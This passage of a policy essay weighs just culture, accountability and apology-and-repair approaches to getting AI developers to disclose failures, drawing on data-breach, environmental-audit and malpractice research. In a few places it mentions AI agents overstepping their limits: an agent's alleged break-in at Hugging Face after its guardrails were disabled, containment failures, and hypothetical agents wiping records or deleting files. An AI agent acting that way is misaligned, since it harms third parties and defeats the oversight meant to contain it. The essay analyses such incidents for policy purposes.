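Marx still wants victims to be compensated, but separately from discipline, as in New Zealand, where a public scheme pays injured patients and the authorities deal with reckless doctors. He also considers the organization responsible for the harm itself. His theory is about employees, so it doesn't by itself show that an AI company should escape liability.

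### Who draws the line

Dekker objects that these categories look more objective than they are. Somebody has to decide whether a shortcut was at-risk or reckless, and different people will decide differently. For Dekker, everything turns on who gets to draw the line. Together with Breakey, he has called for fair procedures that settle who judges, how they establish that someone broke a rule and what protection the accused has, as Woodlock (2022) explains in *Procedural justice for all?*

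Cromie and Bott, whose work Woodlock reviews, surveyed staff at six sites of an aircraft maintenance company. The staff took just culture principles into account but disagreed about how much discipline to impose. Those at North American sites were harsher than those at European sites, and operational staff were harsher than engineers and managers. Letting colleagues judge each other may make the process seem fairer, but not necessarily more lenient.

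Marx accepts that local custom largely decides what counts as reckless. He says everyone would condemn a surgeon who didn't scrub before operating, but hospitals tolerate doctors who follow hand-washing standards only about half the time on their rounds. He also found that hospital staff judged a doctor and a nurse very differently for the same lapse. AI companies have had much less time to develop shared customs, so it may be unclear whether letting a test agent reach the open internet is reckless or just a common shortcut. The company making that judgment may also have an interest in the outcome, since calling one engineer reckless can make everyone else look careful.

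An employer can't promise what a prosecutor or court will do. After a Helios Airways plane crashed in 2005, a Greek court convicted a maintenance engineer of manslaughter by negligence. The engineer won on appeal, but the legal fight lasted eight years. The same problem arose in medicine when Tennessee prosecuted the nurse RaDonda Vaught over a fatal drug error. EU aviation law protects honest mistakes but not "gross negligence", so someone deciding whether to report has to guess how others will later apply that term.

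### When anger suppresses disclosure

Does more public anger always make a company less willing to disclose? A simple model suggests that it depends on how likely the failure is to come out anyway. The model is illustrative, and its numbers are made up. The company's net gain from disclosing is

B + k(pC − D)

where

- D is the cost of disclosing
- C is the cost if the company hides the failure and somebody finds out
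- p is the chance of that happening
- B is the benefit of disclosing, such as greater trust
- k is the severity of public anger, which multiplies both costs.

If B is zero and k is one, this is the same comparison as the earlier one between P and q(P + H).

Suppose D is 20, C is 100 and B is 2. The company discloses when the gain is positive.

| Chance of discovery (p) | Gain when k = 1 | Gain when k = 2 | Gain when k = 3 |
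| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | −8 | −18 | −28 |
| 0.19 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.30 | 12 | 22 | 32 |

When discovery is unlikely (p = 0.1), doubling the anger makes disclosure even less attractive, lowering the gain from −8 to −18. When discovery is more likely (p = 0.3), doubling the anger raises the gain from 12 to 22, because hiding the failure is now riskier than disclosing it. Anger discourages disclosure when p is below D/C, here 0.2, and encourages it when p is above. The model is therefore compatible with evidence that tougher enforcement makes companies report themselves more often, as long as enforcement also makes discovery likely.

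Anger changes the company's decision only in the middle row, where the company would disclose the failure at k = 1 and hide it at k = 3. With these numbers, tripling the anger changes the decision only if p is between 0.18 and about 0.193. If B is 10 instead of 2, the range widens to between 0.10 and about 0.167. So anger silences companies that have a good reason to disclose and a fair chance of keeping the failure secret, since a company with nothing to gain from disclosure would have hidden the failure anyway.

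The result depends on anger raising C and D by the same proportion. If the public is much more forgiving of a confession than of a cover-up, C grows faster than D and anger is more likely to encourage disclosure. The model also treats disclosure as all or nothing, but Dekker and Laursen's operators, who reported because discovery was likely, left out most of what mattered.

### The option of not looking

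A company can avoid the choice between disclosing and hiding by not looking for failures in the first place. Suppose p is 0.3, and that a company that can truthfully say it didn't know pays 50 when a failure comes out, instead of 100. Its expected costs are then:

| Choice | Expected cost when k = 1 | Expected cost when k = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find the failure and hide it | 30 | 60 |
| Find it and disclose it | 18 | 38 |
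| Don't look | 15 | 30 |

This company would disclose any failure it found, so it does best by not looking. As public anger rises, the advantage of not looking over disclosing grows from 3 to 8. Penalties for concealment don't help, because the company isn't concealing anything. At k = 1, it would start looking only if it stood to lose more than 60 by pleading ignorance.

The calculation leaves out the main reason to look for faults, which is to fix them before they hurt somebody. It also assumes that outsiders are equally likely to discover a failure whether or not the company looks. A company that doesn't look has fewer logs to hand over and fewer employees who could talk, so the temptation not to look may be greater than calculated.

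Companies can also avoid bad news for reasons that have little to do with punishment. Kroll and colleagues describe how risk staff at Silicon Valley Bank found in a test that the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates. They responded by changing the assumptions in the bank's risk model, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later. Kroll and colleagues blame the pursuit of short-term profit and a culture that rejected unwelcome information. Promising such a company lighter punishment might not make it more willing to look for problems.

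### The breach reports that lawyers don't want

Some of the best evidence that companies bury their findings comes from data breaches. A company whose systems are hacked often hires forensic investigators to work out how it happened. In the US, people who sue the company can demand its documents, including the investigators' report. *Privilege Under Fire*, by the law firm Baker Donelson, warns that a report that isn't legally protected can be a "roadmap for plaintiffs".

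Two legal rules can keep such a report secret. Attorney-client privilege protects communications made to obtain legal advice, including those with experts who help the lawyer give it. Work-product immunity protects material that lawyers or their consultants prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Companies therefore often have a lawyer hire the investigators. This was still standard advice in June 2026, when the law firm Greenberg Traurig recommended it in Mondaq's *Cyber Incident Response*.

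Courts have become less willing to accept the arrangement. *Privilege Under Pressure* (Dissent, 2025) summarizes the same firm's account of four cases between 2020 and 2023, starting with one about a breach at the bank Capital One. The firm advised assuming that privilege won't cover communications with forensic investigators.

Many lawyers who handle data breaches prefer to have no written report at all. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on interviews with 69 people who deal with breaches, including lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators. About half of the 23 breach lawyers said they normally told investigators not to write a final report, and none always encouraged one. One lawyer had commissioned written reports in about 75% of cases before the Capital One ruling, but went without one at least 75% of the time afterwards. An investigator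 estimated that lawyers requested a formal report less than 5% of the time, because it would have to "document all the screw ups".

The worst security failures were the least likely to be written up. Several lawyers said they would be unlikely to want a report if the company's security had been extremely poor or a lawsuit was likely, but more likely to want one if hackers had got past good defenses. Anyone learning from the reports that were written would therefore overestimate how good companies' security had been.

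Lawyers also shaped the reports that investigators did write. One asked for "no adjectives, no adverbs", and a former investigator recalled arguing with lawyers for two or three days about whether a report could say that a server was vulnerable. The first lawyer also didn't want recommendations in writing, because if an investigator listed nine fixes and the client made only three, a later victim could point to the other six.

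The damage can spread well beyond the company. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) reports that one of the largest US cyber insurers saw a forensic report in fewer than 5% of claims. Without these reports, it is harder to learn which defenses work. Some regulators had almost given up asking for them. A company can comply with a law requiring it to announce a breach without leaving any written account of the cause.

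The two papers draw on the same interviews, so they aren't independent evidence. Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common a practice is or what causes it. Some of the lawyers' behavior may have more to do with their business than with fear of lawsuits. Lawyers who got much of their work from insurers were especially likely to avoid reports, and some interviewees thought stressing privilege helped lawyers stay in charge. Many lawyers also believed they could pass on the lessons orally, and some complained that investigators' recommendations were generic or an attempt to sell more services. Neither paper measured whether companies without written reports suffered more breaches later.

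The evidence that companies avoid looking for failures is weaker. Several lawyers told Schwarcz and colleagues that part of their job was to prevent security audits that would make a client look bad. Woods and colleagues describe a case in which a test of a client's defenses went terribly and the lawyer told the testers to leave their report as a draft. Some lawyers feared that companies might skip such tests because courts rarely keep the results secret, but most thought the need for security usually outweighed that risk.

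These lawyers feared lawsuits most, so waiving regulatory fines would do little to bring the reports back. Making all the reports confidential, however, would make it harder for victims to sue. Schwarcz and colleagues propose keeping the investigation confidential but requiring companies to disclose specified evidence about what happened.

AI companies may behave the same way. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) see "no reason to think AI will be immune", though they argue by analogy from cyber insurance. An AI developer may find it harder than a breached company to do without written findings, because its engineers need them to fix the model. But those findings may also do the developer more harm, since it built the system that failed, while a breached company can blame a hacker.

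Neither the breach researchers nor Marx, Dekker and Laursen tested how punishment affects AI developers. A direct test would compare what developers investigate, write down and disclose before and after a change in their legal risk. Counting only public disclosures would miss failures that developers never looked for or never wrote down.

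## The case that accountability has to come first

People who put accountability first can accept that fear of punishment makes reports less candid, but they doubt that the answer is to remove that fear, at least when a company has hurt someone.

### What wrongdoers and victims are owed

Suppose managers at an AI company knew that a test agent could break into other firms' systems, ignored their engineers' warnings and left it running. The agent then wiped a hospital's records. A retributivist thinks these managers deserve punishment whether or not it makes anyone safer. On this view, letting them off in exchange for a full account would be wrong even if everyone else benefited.

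A just culture would punish these managers too, because they were reckless. The two sides disagree about promises made before anyone knows the facts. For example, a government that offers immunity to whoever reports first would protect reckless managers along with honest ones.

Some victims want a decision on whether the company did wrong as much as they want money, and an insurance fund can pay them without one. A government that promises a company lighter treatment gives up a claim to accountability that belongs partly to the victim, who had no say in the promise. If the promise rules out lawsuits, the victim also loses the power to demand the company's documents. Liability discourages some reports, but lawsuits also uncover records that companies would not have volunteered.

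A lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in could bring out what OpenAI employees knew, because a court can compel them to testify. A public interest law group called LASST sued OpenAI in September 2026. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports its allegation that employees or officers caused the break-in knowingly or through willful blindness. LASST also says that OpenAI disabled its agents' cyber guardrails and gave them tasks they couldn't solve as intended.

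The suit came ten weeks after OpenAI had named itself as responsible, however. Other developers could conclude that a self-report attracts lawsuits.

### Care before the harm

Liability can also prevent accidents by making companies pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and cuts the chance of a $50 million accident from 5% to 1%. It prevents $2 million of harm on average, so a company that has to pay for all the harm it causes will buy it. If the company expects to pay for only a quarter of the harm, it would save only $500,000 on average and wouldn't buy the safeguard.

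This partly answers Marx's point that punishment does little to stop a doctor from accidentally writing 100 mg instead of 10 mg. Liability gives the hospital a reason to buy software that flags unusual doses. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Lotz that an injunction could push OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop AI.

Some of the best evidence that public blame makes companies careful comes from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, which sent a press release to local media when a penalty exceeded a certain amount. Johnson (2014), later published in the *American Economic Review*, compared workplaces whose penalties fell just above the cutoff with those just below it, reasoning that only chance separated them. Vet Candy's *Publicizing OSHA violations increases compliance* reports the study's main finding that a single press release could improve compliance at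 other facilities by 73%, and that OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to get the same effect.

But these press releases were about violations that inspectors had found. If OSHA had publicized violations that companies reported themselves, nearby companies might have decided not to report their own, to avoid the same embarrassment.

### A company is not a frightened nurse

The case for protecting people who report was built around individuals with little power. A nurse makes a mistake in seconds, under conditions somebody else chose, and may lose a career over it. An AI company makes its important decisions over months, with advice from lawyers, and earns money by launching early. If it escapes punishment, it might gain from repeating the mistake, which a nurse usually would not.

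Companies also decide how hard to look for their own failures. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) report in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* that finding leaks at Occidental Petroleum's Texas facilities meant monitoring 140,000 points and analyzing 4 million to 7 million readings. A company won't learn about most of its leaks unless it pays for that work, however safe its employees feel about reporting. The same is probably true of an AI developer whose agents produce more logs than anyone can read. According to Pfaff and Sanchirico, firms also worry that finding a problem makes a regulator more likely to find it, so both cost and fear can discourage them from looking.

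*Profitable Misconduct* (Admati and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical analysis, argues that reducing penalties for companies that report themselves or set up compliance programs can increase total harm by making misconduct more profitable. It also argues that lawmakers need to consider how companies pay their managers. For example, a manager whose bonus depends on this year's launches may not care about a fine that shareholders will pay in five years.

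The data-breach lawyers described earlier were least likely to want a written report when a client's security had been extremely poor. People who favor protection see this as valuable lessons being lost to fear of lawsuits, while people who favor accountability see it as negligent companies keeping evidence from those they harmed. Both descriptions are accurate, so the breach evidence doesn't settle which side is right.

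### When immunity becomes negligence

Guerrero and Innes (2008), in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, set out a model of how leniency affects both reporting and care. A polluter that hides an accident pays a fine *f* if an inspector finds it, which happens with probability *r*. A polluter that reports the accident pays a fraction α of the fine. Reporting is cheaper when

αf < rf, or equivalently α < r.

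So the discount has to be large enough that a company expects to lose less by reporting an accident than by hiding it and risking being caught. It also has to cover the cost of looking for accidents, because in the model a company that doesn't audit itself never learns that it has had one. But a larger discount reduces what an accident costs the company, so the company will spend less on preventing one.

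Suppose the fine is $1 million and the chance of an inspection is 30%. These numbers are invented and exclude the cost of audits.

| Fine for a company that reports | Does it report? | Expected fine per accident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million | No | $300,000 |
| $250,000 | Yes | $250,000 |
| Nothing | Yes | Nothing |

With a fine of $250,000, the company still reports and keeps most of its incentive to be careful. Full immunity would remove the fine as a reason for care without producing any more reporting. In the full model, inspectors can still penalize a company for sloppy precautions, so some incentive would remain even under full immunity. Guerrero and Innes conclude that the best policy includes some leniency, because companies that audit themselves can catch accidents early and limit the damage.

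Guerrero and Innes then tested the idea on US states, which had passed different laws to encourage environmental audits. Some reduced the penalties for companies that reported themselves (limited immunity), and others waived them completely (sweeping immunity). Many also granted "privilege", which keeps an audit report out of evidence in legal proceedings. They tracked toxic emissions and government inspections by industry in each state from 1989 to 2003. Privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce both emissions and inspections, while sweeping immunity increased them, apparently because companies took less care and regulators had to watch them more closely.

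This is good evidence against full immunity, but also against the view that leniency only ever helps polluters. The study controls for permanent differences between states and for nationwide trends, but it can't rule out that something else changed at about the same time in the states that passed sweeping laws.

### Do companies confess when they fear being caught?

If credible enforcement leads companies to report themselves, accountability and candor conflict much less than Marx and Dekker suggest. Researchers have tested whether it does by studying the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) 1995 Audit Policy. The EPA can waive the punitive part of a company's fine, or reduce it by 75%, if the company finds a violation, promptly reports it, fixes it and takes steps to prevent another. The agency also gives a loose assurance that it won't refer the case for criminal prosecution. Nearly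 3,500 facilities reported violations under the policy between 1997 and 2003.

For *Coerced Confessions*, Short and Toffel (2008) compiled a large data set to study what led facilities to report their own violations under the policy. Facilities were more likely to do so if regulators had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them, or if the EPA had singled out their industry for extra scrutiny. In one such campaign, the agency wrote to small steel mills offering them a chance to disclose violations before it and the states increased inspections.

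Short and Toffel also found more self-reporting among facilities that had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Guerrero and Innes cite a 2006 study by Stafford that found state audit laws generally had a similar effect. Every facility Short and Toffel studied could get a reduced fine under the Audit Policy. Their results therefore suggest that enforcement brings in reports when companies also have something to gain by reporting, but don't show that enforcement would do so by itself.

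The effect of inspections is also in dispute. Stretesky (2006), in *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment*, compared all 551 companies that used the policy over two years with 551 that hadn't used it and had been caught breaking an environmental law. The study found no evidence that inspections or enforcement led companies to use the policy. But regulators presumably caught many of the second group by inspecting them, which would make it hard to find more inspections in the first group. An earlier study by Stretesky and Gabriel, limited to Clean Air Act violations, did find more self-reporting in industries and regions with many inspections.

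Evidence from accounting is less favorable to the case for accountability. Pfarrer and colleagues studied more than 2,500 public companies over eight years, including 170 that voluntarily corrected earnings they had misstated. Companies were more likely to do this under informal pressure from others in their industry, and less likely to do it in response to formal sanctions. So enforcement doesn't always encourage companies to admit mistakes, and nobody has established whether it would encourage or discourage AI companies.

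The kinds of violations companies report matter as much as how often they report them. Pfaff and Sanchirico compared violations that companies reported under the EPA's Audit Policy with those the agency found itself. The self-reported violations were typically minor, more likely to involve paperwork and less likely to involve emissions. A regulator that judged the policy by the number of reports could think it was a great success while learning little about the worst pollution.

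Both the companies that came forward and the EPA seem to have benefited. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007) examined what happened afterwards under the Clean Air Act. Regulators gave less scrutiny to facilities that had reported themselves, especially those with clean records, and the facilities' compliance improved. Part of that improvement could be illusory if inspectors were more lenient with companies that had cooperated.

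The biggest obstacle to applying any of this to AI is that the Audit Policy excludes violations that caused serious harm or might have posed an imminent danger to the public. The EPA studies therefore mostly cover events that don't make people angry, so they provide little evidence about whether a company would report that its AI system had killed someone.

### Punishing the cover-up

The conviction of Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former chief security officer, is an example of a concealment penalty. In 2016, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating Uber, two hackers broke into the company's data storage on Amazon's servers and copied records of millions of users.

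Sullivan's team treated the hack as a "bug bounty", a reward companies pay researchers for finding and reporting security flaws. According to Courthouse News' *Ninth Circuit upholds conviction of ex-Uber security chief in data breach cover-up* (2025), the hackers also had to sign nondisclosure agreements. Researchers who claim these rewards aren't supposed to steal the data, so the label made a crime look like a routine payment.

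In October 2022 a jury found Sullivan guilty of obstructing the FTC's proceedings and of misprision of a felony, which means concealing a known serious crime. He received three years' probation (US Attorney's office, *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years' Probation*) and had to pay a $50,000 fine. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in *USA v. Sullivan* (2025), and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to its *Order List* (2026) for June 29.

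Neither crime was having weak security. The hackers committed the felony, and Sullivan could have reported it without facing either charge. Even someone who thinks Uber's security staff deserved protection for honest mistakes can support a penalty like this, because it doesn't make reporting riskier. The same reasoning applies to the robotaxi company Cruise, which gave regulators a false report about a crash.

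Sullivan's case is a limited model for AI because it involved an open federal investigation and active steps to disguise what had happened. Neither may be present when an AI developer finds a dangerous failure in its logs and tells nobody. Bloomberg Law's *Uber's Ex-Security Officer Can't Shake Obstruction Conviction* (2025) reports that Sullivan argued, unsuccessfully, that prosecutors relying on withheld information had to prove a duty to disclose it. But prosecutors would still find it much harder to build an obstruction case without a proceeding to obstruct. To punish silence alone, lawmakers would probably first need to create a duty to report.

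A security chief who remembers the Sullivan case has a strong reason not to sign off on a cover-up, but may also prefer not to know too much.

### The autonomy defense

Accountability also requires a defendant. If an AI agent deletes a customer's accounts, the developer and the business using the agent could each say that the agent acted by itself. If a court accepted that argument from both, the customer would have nobody to hold responsible.

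California passed a law, AB 316, to prevent this. Its central rule, in *section 1714.46* of the California Civil Code, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the alleged harm autonomously. The State Assembly approved the final version 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). The state's labor federation supported the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* analysis.

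The law took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm Baker Botts calls it "narrow but targeted". It doesn't make companies pay for everything their AI systems do. The customer whose accounts disappeared would still have to prove, for example, that the developer hadn't taken ordinary care. The developer could argue that something else caused the loss, that the customer had been careless, or that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do.

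The last of these still leaves developers a version of the old argument. A developer can't argue that the agent chose to do it, but it can argue that no reasonable company would have expected the agent to do it. Unlike the first argument, the second is about what the company knew and should have tested, and a plaintiff can use the company's own records to answer it.

Incident reports take on new legal importance when liability depends on whether a harm was foreseeable. If a developer has already recorded an agent deleting files in a test, it will struggle to argue that the next deletion was unforeseeable. A careful company would respond by fixing the agent, but a less careful one might stop recording such incidents, as Marx and Dekker would predict.

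AB 316 therefore leaves fewer cases in which nobody is legally responsible, but it doesn't close Danaher's retribution gap, since a company can lose a civil case without anyone there deserving to be punished. The law can, however, bring more cases to the point where a court examines who knew what, and some of those cases may reveal a culprit.

### What the just-culture side can answer

A supporter of just culture can accept much of this. Marx's theory protects employees, and an AI company could pay its victims in full without disciplining the engineer who reported the problem. Trout and colleagues want governments both to clarify who is liable for AI harms and to make voluntary reporting easier. They recommend mandatory disclosure of severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymized database at NIST, modeled on the one NASA runs for aviation.

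The two policies still conflict. When an engineer's report can lead to a lawsuit against the employer, the employer has a reason to discourage engineers from writing reports, even if it never punishes anybody. Protection for individuals would have to cover dismissal and also quiet pressure, which is hard to prove.

The just-culture side has a stronger reply, which is that inspections can frighten companies into reporting only if there is something for inspectors to find. An enforcement official quoted by Corporate Compliance Insights called it "a gamble" for companies to hide misconduct, since a whistleblower, a wiretap, a competitor or a foreign government could expose it. Many AI failures are much less likely to be exposed. If an agent misbehaves inside a developer's own test environment, there may be no victim to complain and no outsider to notice. Heavier punishment would then mainly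 give the company another reason to say nothing, as the disclosure model in the previous section predicts for failures that are unlikely to come out.

In *Safe for Whom*, published on the website CircleID, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, describes filing a report with NASA after a garbled radio call led him to clip restricted airspace. NASA had no power to punish anyone, and filing promptly brought limited immunity. Accascina wants AI companies to have a similar place to report failures. A reader, Justin Philip Flores, replied that air traffic controllers can see a plane in the wrong place without anyone reporting it, while an AI overseer depends on what companies volunteer. Flores also thought that lawmakers would struggle to justify offering AI companies immunity after a summer of containment failures. Accascina called it a "very good point" and answered that a shared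 system of record was at least better than none.

Flores's objection applies to tough enforcement as well as to immunity. Without an independent way to detect failures, a regulator can't tell under either policy whether companies are hiding them. Both sides therefore have reason to want inspectors with access to developers' logs, and protection for whistleblowers.

The accountability and just-culture sides still disagree about how to treat a company that was careless, hurt someone badly and then told the whole truth. The accountability side finds leniency least acceptable here, because there is a victim and somebody was at fault. For the just-culture side, this company's report may be the one others can learn the most from. The two sides also disagree about senior managers, who can make honest mistakes like other employees but also set the deadlines and budgets that make other people's mistakes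 likely.

The two sides also disagree about what to do until regulators can detect AI failures for themselves. Someone who puts accountability first would build that capacity before offering companies any leniency, because the offer is hard to withdraw once companies rely on it. A defender of just culture would offer protection now, because the failures are already happening and the companies are often the only ones who know about them.

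## The case for apology and repair, and how apology laws have worked

Supporters of apology and repair argue that many injured people want an explanation, an apology, compensation and proof that the same thing won't happen to anyone else, and that they get angrier when nobody offers these things. If so, a company could reduce the demand for punishment by being candid, and would have less to fear from reporting an incident honestly.

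Most of the evidence comes from American medicine. Most states have passed laws to encourage doctors to apologize. Some hospitals also investigate injuries, explain them and offer money before anyone sues, and these programs have had better results than the laws.

### What injured people say they want

Researchers have often asked patients and families why they sued. *Sorry is Never Enough*, a 2016 draft paper by McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, cites a survey by Hickson and colleagues of families who had filed malpractice claims over injuries around the time of birth. About a third said their doctors hadn't spoken openly with them, and half said the doctors had tried to mislead them. A review of the research, *The Role of Apology Laws in Medical Malpractice* (2021), adds that some patients sue to get information or protect future patients, and that many say they sued because nobody apologized.

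Such surveys can't show how many lawsuits an apology would have prevented. People who have sued may prefer to give reasons other than money, and the surveys leave out patients who got no apology and never sued. In experiments, people who imagine suffering a medical error generally say they would be less likely to sue if the doctor apologized, but they don't face real medical bills. Van Horn, who has studied real claims, said in a press release on Newswise that "people sue for money". An injured patient can be angry and also need to pay for years of care, so an apology without an offer of compensation may not achieve much.

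The 2021 review lists four elements of an effective apology: acknowledging the harm, showing remorse, offering to repair the damage and promising to change. Patients who know that an error harmed them but receive only sympathy are considerably more likely to be angry and to sue than those who receive a full apology. Sympathy alone sometimes leads to a worse outcome than saying nothing. An AI company would take that risk if it expressed regret for "any inconvenience" after its agent deleted a customer's files.

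In a 2007 survey that the review describes, 95% of 338 US doctors felt obliged to tell patients about harmful errors, but only 41% said they had ever disclosed a minor error and 5% a major one. Some may never have made a major error, so these figures don't show how many failed to disclose errors. In a survey of hospital risk managers cited in *Does Sorry Work?* (Ho and Liu, 2011), 92% said they would respond to a mistake with an explanation, 68% with an apology and only 33% by accepting responsibility.

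Sidney Dekker has promoted a restorative version of just culture, which focuses on who was harmed, what they need and who has a duty to provide it. David Marx's version focuses instead on what an employee chose to do and what response that choice deserves. In the case of the nurse who missed a medical chatbot's dangerous recommendation, the patient may need treatment, money and an explanation, and the nurse may need support. The nurse would have a duty to tell the whole story, and the hospital would have a duty to pay for the treatment and change the conditions that led to the mistake. This can start before anyone decides whether the nurse's shortcut was reckless, although the hospital would still have to deal with a nurse who knowingly endangered patients.

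The approach borrows from criminal justice. Shem-Tov, Raphael and Skog (2024), in *Can Restorative Justice Conferencing Reduce Recidivism?*, describe conferences that end in a formal agreement, in which the accused takes responsibility and promises to make amends. They say earlier evidence is mixed on whether such programs prevent reoffending. Research on offenders can't show whether such programs would make a company more candid.

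### How an apology law works

An apology can normally be used as evidence in a lawsuit. A driver who says "I'm sorry, I was looking at my phone" after a crash has effectively admitted fault. According to the medical site MDedge, courts let juries hear such statements because people rarely confess to things that aren't true. Lawyers therefore often tell doctors not to apologize, and apology laws are meant to remove the worry that an apology will be used against them.

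Suppose a doctor tells a patient, "I'm sorry you're in pain, and it happened because I misread the monitor." States differ in how much of that statement they let a jury hear.

| State's law | "I'm sorry you're in pain" | "I misread the monitor" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No apology law | Jury can hear it | Jury can hear it |
| Partial apology law | Jury can't hear it | Jury can hear it |
| Full apology law | Jury can't hear it | Jury can't hear it |

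Massachusetts passed the first apology law in 1986. Now 39 states, the District of Columbia and Guam have rules of this kind, according to KevinMD's *Medical apology laws don't reduce malpractice lawsuits* (2026). The 2021 review counted only nine states with full laws, and earlier researchers counted five or eight, partly because it can be hard to tell whether a law is full or partial. North Dakota's law mentions "apology" but not fault, and the review classifies it as partial. Ohio's law also mentions "apology", and a court there at first interpreted it as partial. Later, a man sued a psychiatrist over his wife's suicide in the hospital, and the Ohio courts decided that an apology includes an admission of error. A doctor in another state whose law has similar wording can't be sure that it protects an admission of error.

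Even a full law protects only the doctor's words, not the facts. The patient in the example couldn't quote the doctor at trial, but would know from the apology what to look for, and could still obtain the monitor's records and hire an expert to show that the doctor had misread them.

Lawmakers hoped that apologies would prevent more lawsuits than they caused. Ho and Liu, who are economists, built a model of this. In simplified form, an apology changes the chance that a patient sues by

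E + S − R

where

- E is the effect of the apology's value as evidence
- S is the effect of easier settlement, which makes starting a claim less risky
- R is the patient's greater reluctance to sue a doctor who has apologized.

An apology law reduces E to zero, so apologizing prevents lawsuits if R is greater than S. But this version of the model assumes that patients already know whether the doctor made a mistake. When they don't, they can learn from an apology that they have a case, and no rule of evidence can undo that. Ho and Liu warned that this could lead to more lawsuits.

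### More lawsuits for doctors who don't operate

The most detailed study of real claims suggests that their warning was justified. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019), in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, used records for 2004 to 2011 from a national malpractice insurer that covered about 90% of the US doctors in one specialty, roughly 9,000 people, some of whom performed surgery. They had to keep the insurer and the specialty secret to get the data. JD Supra's *Doctors, Don't Expect a Partial 'Sorry' to Reduce Liability* puts the size of the dataset at 75,000 physician-years, counting each doctor once for every year in the data.

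Twenty states adopted partial apology laws during this period, so the researchers could compare doctors' risks with and without one. They left full laws out of the published analysis because so few states had them.

| Effect of a partial apology law | Doctors who performed surgery | Doctors who didn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of claims | No clear change | No clear change |
| Chance that a claim became a lawsuit | No clear change | 46% higher |
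| Payments to patients | No clear change | More than doubled |

A claim here means any demand for compensation, and about two-thirds of claims went to court. The paper also compares the result for non-surgeons with the national average, finding that an apology law raised their chance of facing a lawsuit to almost one and a half times that average.

McMichael and colleagues think the two groups differ because of what patients already know. A patient who finds out that a surgeon left a sponge inside them knows without an apology that something went wrong, but one whose illness gets worse may blame bad luck unless the doctor apologizes for missing a symptom. Viscusi said in the press release that apologies "alert the injured patients to the physicians' errors".

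This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit the results perfectly. If apologies had revealed errors that patients would otherwise have missed, the number of claims should have risen, but it didn't. Perhaps patients who would have complained anyway learned enough from the apology to go to court. Or perhaps doctors offered sympathy, which is all a partial law protects, but no explanation, and patients suspected them of hiding something. The researchers couldn't tell which because the insurer's records didn't include what doctors said to patients.

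The 2021 review argues that full laws would work better because they protect the kind of apology patients want. The 2016 draft of McMichael and colleagues' paper, which did include full laws, gives this little support. It found that full laws raised non-surgeons' chance of facing a lawsuit by 75% relative to the national average, compared with 50% for partial laws. Full laws also cut the average payment by $65,000, but mainly because more claims ended with the patient getting nothing. This evidence is weak because so few states were involved, but it is not encouraging.

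McMichael's other work also counts against the laws. *Insuring Apologies* (2021) analyzed nineteen years of malpractice insurance premiums and found that apology laws raised them by 10% to 16%. That meant an extra $5,000 a year for general surgeons, $1,700 for internists and $7,200 for obstetricians. The increase for surgeons is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that their risk barely changed. *The Failure of "Sorry"* (2018) examined 1.6 million hospital stays for heart attacks and found that apology laws led to longer stays, possibly because doctors were more cautious about lawsuits.

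Apology laws were supposed to make apologizing safer, but McMichael and colleagues, who studied the laws, advise doctors not to apologize unless they are taking part in a hospital program designed for it.

### Faster settlements in a different set of data

Ho and Liu had reached a more favorable conclusion eight years earlier. They used 225,319 reports from a federal database of malpractice payments to compare changes over time in states that passed apology laws with changes in states that hadn't. In the cases with the most severe injuries, the laws reduced payments by $58,000 to $73,000 and sped up settlements by 19% to 20%. In a companion study, described in *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*, Ho and Liu found that average payments were 13% lower in states with a law.

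Ho and Liu found that the number of paid claims rose by 14% to 15% under apology laws. They argue that most of this increase came from faster settlements rather than from more patients suing, which would have counted against the laws.

For example, suppose that 100 patients injured in 2006 will eventually receive a payment, and that 40 have settled by the time the data end. If an apology law speeds up settlements so that 46 have settled by then, the database will contain 15% more payments even though no more patients have sued. In the actual data, the increase was concentrated among recent incidents and disappeared for older ones, as we would expect if settlements were coming sooner. For minor injuries, which usually settle quickly, the number of paid claims fell by 16% to 18%.

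The two teams probably disagree about lawsuits mainly because the federal database contains only claims that ended in payment, and more than half of claims end without one. If apology laws led more patients to sue and lose, those lawsuits would be missing from Ho and Liu's data, even though each one costs money to defend. The insurer's records include them, so McMichael and colleagues have the better evidence on whether the laws reduce lawsuits, at least in the one specialty they studied.

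Missing claims less easily explain why payments fell in one study and rose in the other. The savings Ho and Liu found came from severe injuries across all of medicine, and the undisclosed specialty in the other study may treat a different mix of patients. Both datasets are also old. American patients have gained much better access to their electronic health records since 2011, so an apology today may tell them less that they couldn't find out themselves.

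### Lawsuits are a poor measure of candor

An apology law can help incident reporting even if lawsuits increase. Suppose such a law leads a doctor to admit to missing a tumor on a scan, and the patient sues and wins. A legislator who wanted fewer lawsuits would consider the law a failure, but the patient has learned the truth and received compensation, as a supporter of candor would want. If the doctor had only expressed sympathy and the patient had sued out of suspicion, the law would have neither prevented a lawsuit nor brought out the truth.

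Neither team could distinguish these two cases. Ho and Liu assumed that doctors apologize more when a law protects them, but had no data on whether they did. The 2021 review mistakenly reports that they observed an increase in apologies.

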